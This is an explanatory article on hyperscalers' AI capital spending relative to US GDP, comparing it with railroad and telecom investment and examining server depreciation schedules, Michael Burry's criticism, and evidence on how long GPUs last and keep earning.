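# Asset lifetimes and depreciation in comparisons of AI capital spending with railroads and other infrastructure

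## AI spending as a share of GDP, and the objection that chips do not last

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lasting assets such as buildings, machines and computers. Since 2024 a handful of American technology companies have raised theirs steeply, mostly to build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). Economists and investors often measure this boom by dividing the spending by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, and comparing the result with the same ratio for the railroads of the nineteenth century or the telecom networks of the 1990s. Critics object to the comparison because much of the AI money buys chips and servers that companies expect to replace within a few years, while track, power lines and highways last for decades.

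### Counting the spending

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the economists Wachter and Wachter (2026) divided the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle by US GDP. These five companies have the largest data-center fleets and are called hyperscalers.

| Year | Capex of the five companies ($ billion) | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% |
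| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% |

The 2026 figure comes from the companies' own forecasts, except for Microsoft's share. Microsoft gives no annual guidance, so analysts assembled an estimate. The 2027 figure is much less certain because no company had issued formal guidance for that year. Wachter and Wachter estimated it from contracts, lease commitments and planned capacity.

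Plans for 2026 have since grown. "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree..." (Fortune, October 2026) lists planned spending of about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. If Oracle's plan remains at the earlier $65 billion, the total for the five companies is roughly $805 billion, or about 2.6% of GDP.

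These percentages are approximate, and not only because of forecasting. The companies' worldwide spending is divided by US GDP, so a data center that Microsoft builds in Europe raises the US ratio. The totals also include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's retail warehouses. A crude adjustment assumes that all $155 billion spent in 2022 was unrelated to AI and that such spending has stayed constant since. This lowers the AI share to about 0.7% of GDP in 2025 and 1.9% in the original 2026 forecast.

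Other omissions lower the ratio. The five-company total leaves out xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave, which own data centers and sell computing power to others. Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and four neoclouds had about $38 billion in capital spending in 2025, which would raise that year's share of GDP to about 1.4%.

The US national accounts, compiled by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), have no category for AI, so the usual stand-in is investment in information equipment plus software. In *Talking With Paul Kedrosky*, the economist Krugman (2025) complained that this measure includes some equipment and software unrelated to AI and leaves out data center buildings. In an October 2025 Bloomberg column carried by Advisor Perspectives, Justin Fox put the stand-in at 4.4% of GDP for the second quarter of 2025. He also reported a much lower estimate for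 AI data centers alone, 1.3% of GDP for the year, which the analyst Jens Nordvig had extrapolated from the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

AI spending's share of GDP also differs from its contribution to GDP, because when a US company buys a server made abroad, the national accounts record the purchase as investment and then subtract it as an import. A lot of AI hardware is imported. *The Economics of AI Scale*, a page by the asset manager PIMCO based on national-accounts data, reports that imports of servers and chips have risen by $180 billion since 2023.

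### Telecom and railroads as benchmarks

Paul Kedrosky, an investor and research fellow at MIT, did much to popularize the historical comparison in the summer of 2025. According to Fox, he compared AI capex, at 1.2% of GDP, with telecom spending at the peak of its boom, at 1%, and railroad spending in the late 1800s, at 6%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) brought his work to a wider audience and ranked AI second only to the railroads of the 1880s.

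The estimates for telecom are fairly close, since Wachter and Wachter use a peak of about 1.5% of GDP. The ranking is less certain, because telecom was only one part of the technology boom of the 1990s. Companies of every kind were investing heavily in computers and software, and Fox found that investment in all information equipment and software peaked at 4.6% of GDP at the end of 2000. He concluded in October 2025 that AI had yet to become the force that tech and telecom together had been. On the 2026 forecasts, AI capex far exceeds telecom alone.

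The 6% figure for railroads applies only to their peak. Fox divided the economist Melville Ulmer's estimates of railroad capex by a modern series for nineteenth-century GDP. The ratio approached 6% near the start of the 1870s, but it averaged 2.4% over the 1870s and 1880s and fell to 0.3% in the depression after the financial crisis of 1893. AI capex of 2.4% of GDP in 2026 would therefore be less than half the railroads' peak share and would match their average over two decades of heavy building.

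Ulmer distrusted his figures for single years. In the appendices to *Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities* (1960), he says that for the years before 1912 he had to rely on samples from state railroad commissions, taken on average for every third year, and estimated the missing years from changes in the miles of track in operation. When he tested this method on the years 1912 to 1928, for which reported figures exist, his estimates were off by 12% on average and by 46% at worst.

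The economic historian Fishlow (1966), in *Productivity and Technological Change in the Railroad Sector, 1840–1910*, rejected Ulmer's series for the years before 1910. He found that its total was too small and its spread over time was distorted. For example, Ulmer's series shows spending rising in 1892, although railroads opened less than half as much track as the year before. Fishlow's own totals, in constant 1909 dollars, are 18% below Ulmer's for the 1870s and 18% above them for the 1880s. He published totals only by decade, so they can't be used to calculate a corrected peak. But they give reason to think that Ulmer's numbers are too high for the early 1870s, the source of the near-6% figure.

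### Kedrosky's objection and the three meanings of "life"

Kedrosky himself raised the issue of lifetimes in his July 2025 essay *Honey, AI Capex is Eating the Economy*. The programmer Willison (2025) reproduced the key passage on his blog. "These are not railroads," Kedrosky wrote, "we aren't building century-long infrastructure." He described AI data centers as short-lived facilities whose owners must replace hardware often to protect their margins as computing gets cheaper. In December 2025 he told Krugman that a data center full of GPUs, the main processors used to train and run AI models, is like a "warehouse full of bananas".

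How long a chip lasts depends on whether one means its physical, economic or useful life. Suppose a server costs $300,000. Its physical life is the time until it breaks down, say eight years. Its economic life is the time over which it earns enough to be worth owning. If after four years newer chips do the same work so cheaply that customers will no longer pay what the old server costs to run, its economic life is four years, even though it still works. Its useful life is the number of years over which the company chooses to spread the cost in its books, a practice called depreciation. With a useful life of six years and equal yearly charges, the company records an expense of $50,000 a year. After four years, the server would still be valued at $100,000 in the company's books, even though it was no longer worth running.

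Kedrosky has given two different reasons that chips do not last. In his July essay, he argued that falling costs and thin margins can end a chip's economic life while it still works. By December he was telling Krugman that physical wear, rather than obsolescence, is the main limit on chip life in the largest data centers. He argued that training a model runs chips at full load day and night and puts them under heat stress, whereas answering users' requests loads them more unevenly. The claim about wear needs to be checked against failure records and the claim about obsolescence against rental or resale prices, and one could be right even if the other is wrong.

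### How long the assets last

Fox points out that Americans still use fiber-optic cable from the late 1990s and some railroad infrastructure from 1873, but he finds it hard to imagine that an Nvidia chip from 2025 will be of much use in even ten years.

BEA has more systematic figures, which it uses to estimate the value of all the capital in place in the United States. For most types of asset, it assumes a service life, the number of years it expects the asset to stay in use. It then divides a fixed factor by that life to get the depreciation rate, the fraction of its remaining value that the asset loses each year. For railroad track, the factor is 0.948 and the life is 38 years, which gives a rate of 2.5% a year. For most equipment the factor is higher, typically 1.65, so an asset with a five-year life would lose 33% a year.

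The table uses BEA's list from around 2013. That list has no separate line for data centers or fiber, so those rows use the nearest category. It also gives no single life for computers, whose depreciation BEA calculates from the prices of used machines. The first row therefore shows the useful lives that hyperscalers assume in their own accounts, and critics dispute those figures.

| Asset | Life (years) | Value lost per year | Basis |
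|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | about 5 to 6 | n/a | Company accounts |
| Data-center shell | 36 | 2.5% | BEA, office buildings |
| Power equipment | 33 | 5.0% | BEA, electrical transmission and distribution apparatus |
| Power structures | 45 | 2.1% | BEA, electric light and power |
| Fiber | 40 | 2.4% | BEA, communication structures |
| Railroad track | 38 | 2.5% | BEA, replacement track |
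| Other railroad structures | 54 | 1.8% | BEA |
| Railroad rolling stock | 28 | 5.9% | BEA |
| Highways and streets | 45 | 2.0% | BEA |

An asset still has some value at the end of its service life. Track that depreciates at 2.5% a year keeps about 38% of its value after 38 years. A five-year asset that depreciates at 33% a year keeps about 13% after five years and less than 2% after ten.

The long service lives are uncertain estimates. BEA based its railroad figures on what railroads reported to their regulator in 1983, so they describe modern track and provide little evidence about rails from 1880. None of the railroad assets in the table has a listed life close to a century. In 1999, BEA cut its estimate for highways from 60 years to 45. The categories also include assets with different lives. Communications equipment, which includes the electronics that send signals through a fiber, has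 a listed life of 15 years or less, and internal combustion engines, which drive many backup generators, have a listed life of eight.

### Short-lived and long-lived parts on both sides

Data centers and railroads both have short-lived and long-lived parts. A comparison of chips with track matches the shortest-lived part of a data center with one of the longer-lived parts of a railroad.

Kedrosky told Krugman that equipment makes up roughly 65 to 70% of the cost of a data center. The remaining third or so goes into things that can outlast several generations of chips. At Alphabet, land, buildings and related assets account for about 40% of accumulated technical infrastructure, though its newest spending may be split differently. National accounts data suggest that the recent surge leans more heavily toward hardware. According to PIMCO, spending on data-center structures rose by only about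 $16 billion while server and chip imports rose by $180 billion. That is weak evidence on the cost of any one data center, because the import figures cover servers and chips for every purpose.

Parts of nineteenth-century railroads wore out quickly, especially the wooden ties under the rails, which lasted about as long as hyperscalers now assume a server will. *Confederate Track*, a web history of Southern railroads in the Civil War era, gives untreated ties a life of about five years in the South, where builders usually laid them on bare ground. Ties lasted a little longer farther north. *Railroad Timbers* (2014), which reprints extracts from an 1890 report, gives an average of six to seven years for ties on the Grand Trunk Railway, and eight years for oak ties and five for hemlock on a Michigan line.

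The lifetimes of iron rails varied much more. In the table *Mobile & Ohio Rail Wear Mobile to Baldwyn*, one bar in 3.5 wore out between 1861 and 1865 on 45 miles of track laid in 1855. On 59 miles laid in 1854 with another maker's iron, the rate was one in twelve. These are wartime figures from a single railroad, but they suggest that much of the iron lasted more than a decade. Steel rails lasted longer, and by 1890 they made up 80% of American track. Fishlow used a life of 20 years for locomotives and freight cars, which he took from engineers of the period, and 25 years for passenger cars.

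The roadbed (the grading, embankments, culverts and masonry) did last. Fishlow wrote it down by about 1% a year, and it is the part of a railroad that fits Kedrosky's phrase about century-long infrastructure. It was also most of the cost. Fishlow put rails, ties and the rest of the track at about 30% of construction costs, and rolling stock at perhaps 10% of total investment for most of the century.

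These shares allow a rough comparison of whole projects. Suppose equipment that lasts five years makes up two-thirds of a data center's cost, and a building that lasts 36 years makes up the rest. The owner then uses up about 14% of the original cost each year, equivalent to a life of seven years. For a railroad, assume that 10% of the cost was rolling stock with a 20-year life, 27% was track with an average life of ten years, and 63% was roadbed that lost 1% of its cost a year. The railroad then used up just under 4% of its original cost each year, equivalent to a life of about 26 years. The ten-year figure for track is a guess between the lifetimes of the ties and the rails, and a different guess would change the result. On these assumptions, the data center uses up its cost about four times as fast as the railroad, while comparing a five-year chip with a hundred-year embankment would suggest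 twenty times.

AI spending as a share of GDP includes the cost of replacing short-lived equipment, while the railroad ratio usually quoted beside it largely leaves that cost out. Until new federal rules in 1907, almost all American railroads charged replacement locomotives and cars to operating expenses, so these purchases were not recorded as capital spending. Ulmer worked from the capital accounts and missed them, which is a main reason Fishlow judged Ulmer's total for 1870 to 1910 about $1.6 billion too low, on a corrected figure of $12.3 billion. A hyperscaler that replaces a worn-out server, by contrast, books the new one as capex.

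## Server depreciation schedules and Michael Burry's criticism

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, argued that hyperscalers overstate their profits by choosing useful lives for their servers that are far too long for AI hardware.

### How a longer life raises profit

Suppose a company buys $60 billion of servers and uses straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year. On a three-year schedule it records an expense of $20 billion a year, and on a six-year schedule $10 billion a year. Either way, the total expense is $60 billion and the company pays the same cash on the same day. The six-year schedule makes pre-tax profit $10 billion higher in each of the first three years and $10 billion lower in each of the next three.

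If the company buys $60 billion of servers every year, the choice between a three-year and a six-year life eventually stops affecting its yearly expense. It would be charging for three batches at $20 billion each or six batches at $10 billion each. Both come to $60 billion a year, the same as its purchases.

That equality no longer holds when purchases grow. If a company's purchases rise by 50% a year and it buys $60 billion of servers this year, it bought $40 billion last year and about $27 billion the year before. Assuming it takes a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase, a three-year life means it charges a third of the last three years' purchases, or $42 billion, which is 70% of current purchases. With a six-year life, it charges a sixth of the last six years' purchases, or $27 billion, which is 46%. The longer life adds about $15 billion to this year's profit, and the gain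 grows as long as purchases do.

If growth then stops and purchases stay at $60 billion a year, the annual depreciation charge on the six-year schedule still climbs from $27 billion to $60 billion over the next five years. Hyperscaler capex rose by almost 70% in 2025 and, on the companies' original forecasts, would about double in 2026, so the choice of asset life matters a great deal now.

A company can also change the depreciation life of servers it already owns. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean 2026) notes that the company then spreads the remaining value over the new remaining life and leaves past results unchanged. For example, $60 billion of servers on a four-year life produce a yearly charge of $15 billion, which leaves $30 billion after two years. If the company then moves to a six-year life, four years remain and the yearly charge drops to $7.5 billion, less than the $10 billion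 it would have charged had it used six years from the start.

### What the companies changed

In 2020 Amazon and Microsoft extended the useful life of their servers from three years to four, and Alphabet made the same change in 2021. The table lists later changes and their first-year effects. A dash means that no effect is given.

| Company | Effective | Server life (years) | Disclosed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
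| Amazon | January 2022 | 4 → 5 | Depreciation −$3.6 billion, net income +$2.8 billion |
| Microsoft | July 2022 | 4 → 6 | — |
| Alphabet | 2023 | 4 → 6 | Earnings about +$3 billion |
| CoreWeave | January 2023 | 5 → 6 | Expenses −$20 million |
| Meta | before 2025 | 4 → 5 | — |
| Amazon | January 2024 | 5 → 6 | Depreciation −$3.2 billion, net income +$2.5 billion |
| Oracle | fiscal 2025 | 5 → 6 | — |
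| Meta | January 2025 | 5 → 5.5, most servers | Depreciation −$2.9 billion, net income +$2.6 billion |
| Amazon | January 2025 | 6 → 5, some servers | Depreciation +$1.4 billion, net income −$1.0 billion |

The Amazon figures come from the company's filings, as collected in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. The effects for Meta and CoreWeave come from Sean, and the effect for Alphabet comes from Elder (2026), *Big tech’s $680bn buy-now-book-later problem*. None of the annual reports that Sean checked lists GPUs separately. The companies group AI chips with servers and network equipment, so an outsider cannot see what useful life any of them assumes for AI chips alone.

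On January 1, 2025, Meta began using longer server lives for depreciation, and Amazon began using shorter ones. Meta (2025) announced its change in a footnote to its results, saying only that it had completed an assessment of certain servers and network assets. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 attributes the shorter lives to the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI and machine learning.

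Amazon had also decided in late 2024 to retire some servers and networking equipment early, again citing the pace of AI. According to Behind the Balance Sheet, this cost about $920 million in the last quarter of that year, with another $0.6 billion expected in 2025. The cut in useful life cost more than first forecast. In February 2025 the accounting writer Olga Usvyatsky reported an expected $0.7 billion reduction in that year's operating income, in *Amazon revises server lifespan amid AI shift, impacting 2025 earnings*. The extra depreciation was $217 million in the first quarter, $392 million in the third, and $1.4 billion for the year.

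Still, Amazon's reversal was limited. Shortening a new server's life from six years to five raises its yearly depreciation by one-thirtieth of its purchase price, so a $1.4 billion increase corresponds to about $42 billion of new servers. Amazon's balance sheet, as reproduced by edgar.tools (2026), shows $113 billion of servers and networking equipment at the start of 2025 and $172 billion at the end. This suggests that most of the fleet stayed at six years, although the estimate is crude because the effect is larger for older servers and smaller for those bought during the year. The $1.0 billion cost was also small, at about 1.3% of Amazon's 2025 net income.

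No hyperscaler appears to have changed the useful lives of its servers in 2026. Sean's October 2026 review found no new change in the latest annual reports, and Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter mentions none. In July, Microsoft did extend the depreciation period for its buildings, including data centers and offices, from 15 years to 25. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected the change to bring "a minimal benefit" to operating income, CFO Dive reported.

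The change had a larger effect on Microsoft's reported capex. Hood lowered the figure for 2026 from $190 billion to $175 billion, although actual spending did not change (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft's capex includes finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases, but not operating leases, which they treat more like rent. A lease that covers most of a building's life is a finance lease, so a 15-year lease qualifies if the building has a 15-year life but may not if the life is 25 years. The reclassification removed about $15 billion, or 0.05% of US GDP, from the total used to compare AI capex with GDP.

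### Burry's claim

Burry wrote on X that companies were boosting their earnings by stretching the useful lives of their equipment, which he called "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He argued that companies buying Nvidia chips and servers with a product cycle of two to three years should not be lengthening the useful lives of their computing equipment. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by a total of $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Fortune (2025) reported that this would inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta by 2028. Oracle declined to comment, and Meta did not respond.

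*The Useful Life Question* counts Microsoft among the five companies Burry accused. The accusation that they lengthened their depreciation schedules fits all of them except Amazon, which had already partly reversed its earlier increase. Burry also had a financial interest. At the end of September 2025, his fund held put options, which gain value when a stock's price falls, on about $187 million of Nvidia stock.

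Burry's post gave the final totals and a table of each company's useful lives, which DSHR's Blog (2026) discusses, but no year-by-year calculation that a reader could repeat. A rough estimate suggests that the size is reasonable. It compares a three-year server life with a six-year one, assuming that the five hyperscalers spend two-thirds of their capex on servers and that their combined capex was $155 billion a year from 2021 to 2023. If capex had stayed at its 2025 level of $381 billion through 2028, the shorter life would have added roughly $170 billion to depreciation from 2026 to 2028, close to Burry's figure.

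Burry's figure of $176 billion is about what the calculation gives if servers last three years and spending stops growing. But spending has kept growing, and with capex of $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in each of the next two years, the same calculation gives roughly $530 billion. If Burry was right about the three-year life, his 2025 estimate is now much too low. The calculation doesn't show how he got his number or whether three years is the right life.

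Elder compares Burry's figure with a Morgan Stanley forecast that Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet could record more than $680 billion of depreciation over four years. Morgan Stanley's figure is the total depreciation the companies could charge, while Burry's is the amount he thinks will be missing.

Burry later widened his attack in further posts and Substack essays. According to *Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025), he accused Nvidia of harming its shareholders by paying employees so heavily in stock. He also said that the right comparison was Cisco at the peak of the dot-com bubble, not Enron. That comparison does not fit well with the word "fraud", because Cisco sold real equipment to customers who had overinvested, whereas Enron falsified its accounts. A year later, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) still gave Burry's estimate as $176 billion, although the spending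 plans behind it had since changed.

### Replies from Nvidia and from an accounting specialist

Nvidia responded with a memo to Wall Street analysts. According to Usvyatsky's summary, Nvidia denied that it resembles Enron or WorldCom and defended its financial reporting, investments and stock compensation. Most of that concerns Nvidia's own accounts, while the disputed depreciation is in its customers' accounts. Nvidia argued that customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because they use them for that long, and cited the A100, a 2020 chip that it said was still in heavy use. Nvidia has a financial interest in this claim, since buyers would pay less for chips they expected to scrap after three years.

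Lenders have the opposite interest, because they can lose money if chips become worthless early. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *The Second Contract* that CoreWeave's lenders had also settled on six-year straight-line depreciation for its GPUs. This is only weak support for the longer life, because a lender who expects a customer's contract to repay the loan within a few years has little need to know what the chips will earn in year six.

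Usvyatsky's own reply rests on US accounting rules, under which an asset's useful life is management's best estimate of how long it will benefit the company. This can differ from the asset's physical life and from the economic life that the wider market would assign. She quotes guidance from the accounting firm PwC that describes depreciation as "a process of allocation, not of valuation", so an asset's book value need not match what it would sell for.

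Two companies can therefore give the same chip different useful lives without either breaking the rules. Like Kedrosky, Usvyatsky notes that training may wear out GPUs faster than answering users' requests does. Better cooling can also extend their lives. Differences in use could explain part of the gap between Meta and Amazon, since Meta uses its servers itself, whereas Amazon rents many of its servers to customers who can ask for newer ones. But such differences more plausibly explain a gap between 5 and 5.5 years than one between 3 and 6.

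But Usvyatsky also argued in July 2024 that a six-year life might be unsustainable as data centers moved from ordinary processors (CPUs) to GPUs, and she expects companies that still use it to shorten it, as Amazon did. She disagrees with Burry about what went wrong. When Amazon and Alphabet lengthened their depreciation schedules between 2022 and 2024, they were setting policy for all their servers, and many of those fleets consisted largely of CPUs. They probably never decided to extend the life of GPUs specifically. She thinks it is fairer to criticize companies for not revisiting the policy once GPUs made up more of the fleet.

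This account fits the reasons Amazon gave for changing its server lives. It attributed the longer lives in 2022 to improvements in its hardware, software and data center designs, and the shorter ones in 2025 to the pace of AI development. Companies still buy CPUs, however. Microsoft (2026) said that about two-thirds of its capex in the quarter to June 2026 went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, as customers combined AI with other software. An average life for the whole fleet could therefore be about right even if the life assumed for GPUs was too long.

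### Whether a short product cycle means a short useful life

A product cycle, the time between one model and the next, does not determine how long owners keep using the model they bought. Carmakers release new models every year, but people drive the old ones for a decade or more.

A server's useful life depends on how much each new chip lowers the price of computing. Suppose a server earns $100,000 in its first year and costs $20,000 a year to run. If the price of its work falls by 30% a year, it earns $24,000 in year five and $17,000 in year six, so it is worth running for five years. If the price falls by half each year, it is worth running for only three. The two lifetimes could differ this much even if Nvidia released a new chip every two years in both cases. A shortage of electricity could shorten the life further, since an owner with limited power may want to use an old server's electricity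 for a newer one that does more work with it.

Burry therefore infers useful life too quickly from the product cycle. The pace of new models is a reason to suspect that useful lives are short, and Amazon, which can see its own usage data, shortened its estimate for that reason, but to five years rather than two or three. Rents for older chips are a more direct test than release dates, and Duprey (2026) argues in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* that these rents are evidence against Burry's view.

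Burry could be wrong about servers' useful life and still be partly right about profits. In the example with prices falling by 30% a year, the server earns $177,000 after running costs over its five years, and 90% of that comes in the first three. Straight-line depreciation charges only 60% of the purchase price in those three years. The company would therefore look very profitable at first and much less so later, even if it had chosen the right useful life. US rules allow a schedule that charges more in the early years, which would match these earnings better.

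### Whether "fraud" is the right word

Under US rules, a change in useful life is a change of estimate, so the company applies it from then on, with its auditor's approval, and does not correct earlier results. Usvyatsky explains that to treat the old life as an error, someone would have to show that it was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time, not just in hindsight, or that the company had not followed the accounting rules.

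Fraud requires intent to deceive as well as error, and the public record is evidence against such intent. The companies publish the useful lives they use in their annual reports, and Amazon and Meta disclosed the dollar effect of their changes, whether they lengthened or shortened the lives. Burry built his own table from these published figures. Internal records showing that managers expected GPUs to last three years while telling auditors six would be evidence of intent, but he has not produced any.

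Elder notes that Alphabet, like its peers, discloses so little about depreciation that outsiders cannot know why it considers six years the right lifetime when Nvidia releases a new chip design about every three years. Investors can calculate how much a different lifetime would change profits, but without a separate figure for GPUs they have little basis for judging which lifetime is correct.

Even an honest estimate of how long servers will last doesn't protect shareholders if it proves too long. Suppose a company depreciates $60 billion of servers over six years. After two years it has charged $20 billion and has $40 billion left. If it then concludes that the servers will last only three years in total, it must charge the whole $40 billion in the third year, instead of the $10 billion investors expected.

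## How long AI chips run and keep earning

Failure records, retirement dates, resale prices and rents are all evidence of how long an AI chip lasts, but each measures something different. For example, a chip's rent can fall by more than half within two years and still be several times what the chip costs to run.

### Failures

One widely repeated claim is that GPUs wear out in one to three years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) traces it to a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed architect at Alphabet. The architect reportedly said that a GPU at 60 to 70% utilization typically lasts one or two years, and three at most. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* repeats the quotation, although its writer could not verify the architect's name.

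People also cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 language models on 16,384 H100s, the Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. By Zeoli's count, faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. That pace would mean about nine GPU or memory faults a year for every 100 chips, which some people quote as a 9% failure rate.

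But a training job can be interrupted without any chip failing permanently. The chips in a training run work in step, so a fault in one can force the whole job to restart, and the same chip can often rejoin. After many memory errors, for example, the chip replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare one at the next reset. Meta's engineers had to make a significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days.

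In a later Meta training job, the number of interruptions was a poor guide to how much hardware had broken. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, sorted 678 interruptions on about 32,000 GPUs by cause. GPU memory was the most common cause, at 23%, but others included software bugs, network cables and routine maintenance. Corrupted calculations caused 37 interruptions, and the engineers traced all 37 to seven machines.

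Replacement records are a better guide to physical life. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its staff replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days, or 0.36% a year, and two of 608 H100s in 146 days, or 0.82% a year. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors in those 895 days, about 3,700 for every chip replaced.

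Six replacements are too few to estimate the replacement rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is 0.1% to 0.9% a year for the A100s and 0.1% to 3% for the H100s, so the newer H100 may be no less reliable than the A100. Even at a steady 3% a year, five chips in six would still be running after six years.

Delta's chips were used less heavily than those in a large training run, however. Average utilization was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, and the H100 record covers only five months. According to Zeoli, Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s, Nvidia's 2017 chip, at over 80% utilization for five and a half years, and only 0.4% ever had a double-bit memory error. That figure counts one type of fault rather than replacements. Neither record covers H100s after years of continuous training, which is the case Kedrosky meant when he told Krugman that wear was the main limit.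 Still, both records make a typical life of one to three years very unlikely.

### Retirement and resale

Cloud providers have kept GPUs on offer well past six years. Zeoli reports that Google Cloud shut down its last P100s on September 21, 2026, and that Azure, Microsoft's cloud, retired the V100 in September 2025. The V100 was eight, and both providers had dropped the older K80 when it was about seven. Zeoli gives the P100's age as nine, but *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) dates its design to 2016, which would make it about ten. Zeoli says none of these chips was retired because it had stopped working. Nvidia had dropped support for the V100 from the new version of its CUDA programming software a month before Azure retired it.

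These ages overstate how long a typical chip served, because they run from the model's launch to the withdrawal of the last machines. A V100 that Azure installed in 2019 and switched off in 2025 worked for six years, although the model was by then eight years old. Many V100s left data centers sooner. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) were buying used ones in May 2024 to build DumpsterCluster, a 128-GPU machine made entirely of second-hand parts. They put the typical stay in a data center at about three years, in line with warranty periods, though this is a general statement rather than a count of machines.

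By March 2026, a V100, which launched at $10,000, sold for about $60 in bulk. An A100 with 40 GB of memory, which launched at $12,000 in 2020, sold for about $1,900. Cao and colleagues ran a cluster of V100s for a year and could still serve modern language models on it, but it used so much energy per word that running it made economic sense only where electricity was cheap.

Resale prices fit a six-year life better than a three-year one. The A100 kept 16% of its launch price after almost six years, when six-year straight-line depreciation would have left about 3%. Cao and colleagues give a used price of $18,500 for the H100, about 58% of the roughly $32,000 they give for a new one in 2024. After two years, book value would be 67% of cost on a six-year schedule and 33% on a three-year schedule. The evidence is thin because the A100 and V100 prices come from eBay listings and don't cover the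 first three or four years after launch.

### Rents

Rental prices are best documented for the H100, but sources often mix three kinds. Spot prices are for renting immediately without a commitment, contract prices are for a fixed term such as a year, and list prices are the ones cloud providers publish.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | above $8 | Market rate, kind not stated | Zeoli |
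| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot | Zeoli |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot | Zeoli |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | Zeoli |
| December 2025 | $2 to $3 | Rental index and hyperscalers' on-demand prices | Brightman |
| Early 2026 | below $1 | Spot | Brightman |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | Zeoli |
| September 14, 2026 | $2.75 | Spot index | Zeoli |

Zeoli took the 2024 and 2025 spot figures from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (Brightman, 2026) used an index from Silicon Data, which tracks GPU rents. The clearest evidence of a recovery is the price of one-year contracts, which rose 38% in the five months to March 2026. The September spot price was still well below its early 2025 level. Brightman's spot price of under $1 is hard to reconcile with the other figures, since few customers would sign a contract at $2.35 if they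 could reliably rent the same chip for less than half that price.

Older chips still earn more than they cost to run. Zeoli puts the rental price of an A100 at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, down from $4.10 at Amazon's cloud in 2020, and calculates a decline of 18% a year. The 2020 figure is a list price and the later one is a market price, so the true decline may be smaller. He estimates that an A100 costs about 40 cents an hour to run, roughly 5 cents for electricity and the rest for data center space. At six years old, it therefore earns about three times its running cost.

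### An H100 bought in 2023

Zeoli estimates what an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 would earn over six years. He assumes that the chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage, and that it costs 40 cents an hour to run. He also assumes that customers rent it for 6,132 hours a year, or 70% of the time. For the first three years he uses past spot rents, and for the last three he assumes that the $2.35 contract rate continues.

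His front-loaded alternative to straight-line depreciation is a textbook method called sum-of-years-digits. The numbers from one to six add up to 21, so the company charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21 in the sixth.

| Year | Cash after running costs | Straight-line charge | Profit | Front-loaded charge | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,700 | $25,800 | $11,400 | $21,100 |
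| 2 | $17,800 | $6,700 | $11,100 | $9,500 | $8,300 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,700 | $8,000 | $7,600 | $7,100 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $5,300 | $5,700 | $6,300 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $5,300 | $3,800 | $8,200 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $5,300 | $1,900 | $10,100 |

Half of the $101,000 total arrives in the first two years, when straight-line depreciation charges only a third of the cost. Zeoli objects to this timing but does not dispute a six-year life. In his model of a whole fleet, straight-line depreciation equals 40% of the cash if the fleet stays the same size and 31% if it grows by 50% a year. Front-loaded depreciation equals 40 to 41% in both cases.

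But he overstates how well the front-loaded schedule fits a single chip. He says it tracks the cash within a few points throughout, but measured as shares of the six-year totals, it misses by as much as seven points, compared with 15 for straight-line depreciation. Nearly all of its advantage comes from the first year, and straight-line is closer in years two, three and six. Under the front-loaded schedule, profit would also rise as the chip aged, because the depreciation charge keeps shrinking while the assumed rent stays flat.

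The high early earnings also depend heavily on the purchase date. The first-year figure implies an average rent of about $5.70 an hour, which an owner could get only because H100s were scarce in 2023. Someone who paid the same $40,000 in October 2025 and rented the chip out at $1.70 an hour would clear about $8,000 a year. If rents then held steady, earnings would be the same every year, and recovering the purchase price would take five years.

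### When an H100 stops covering its full cost

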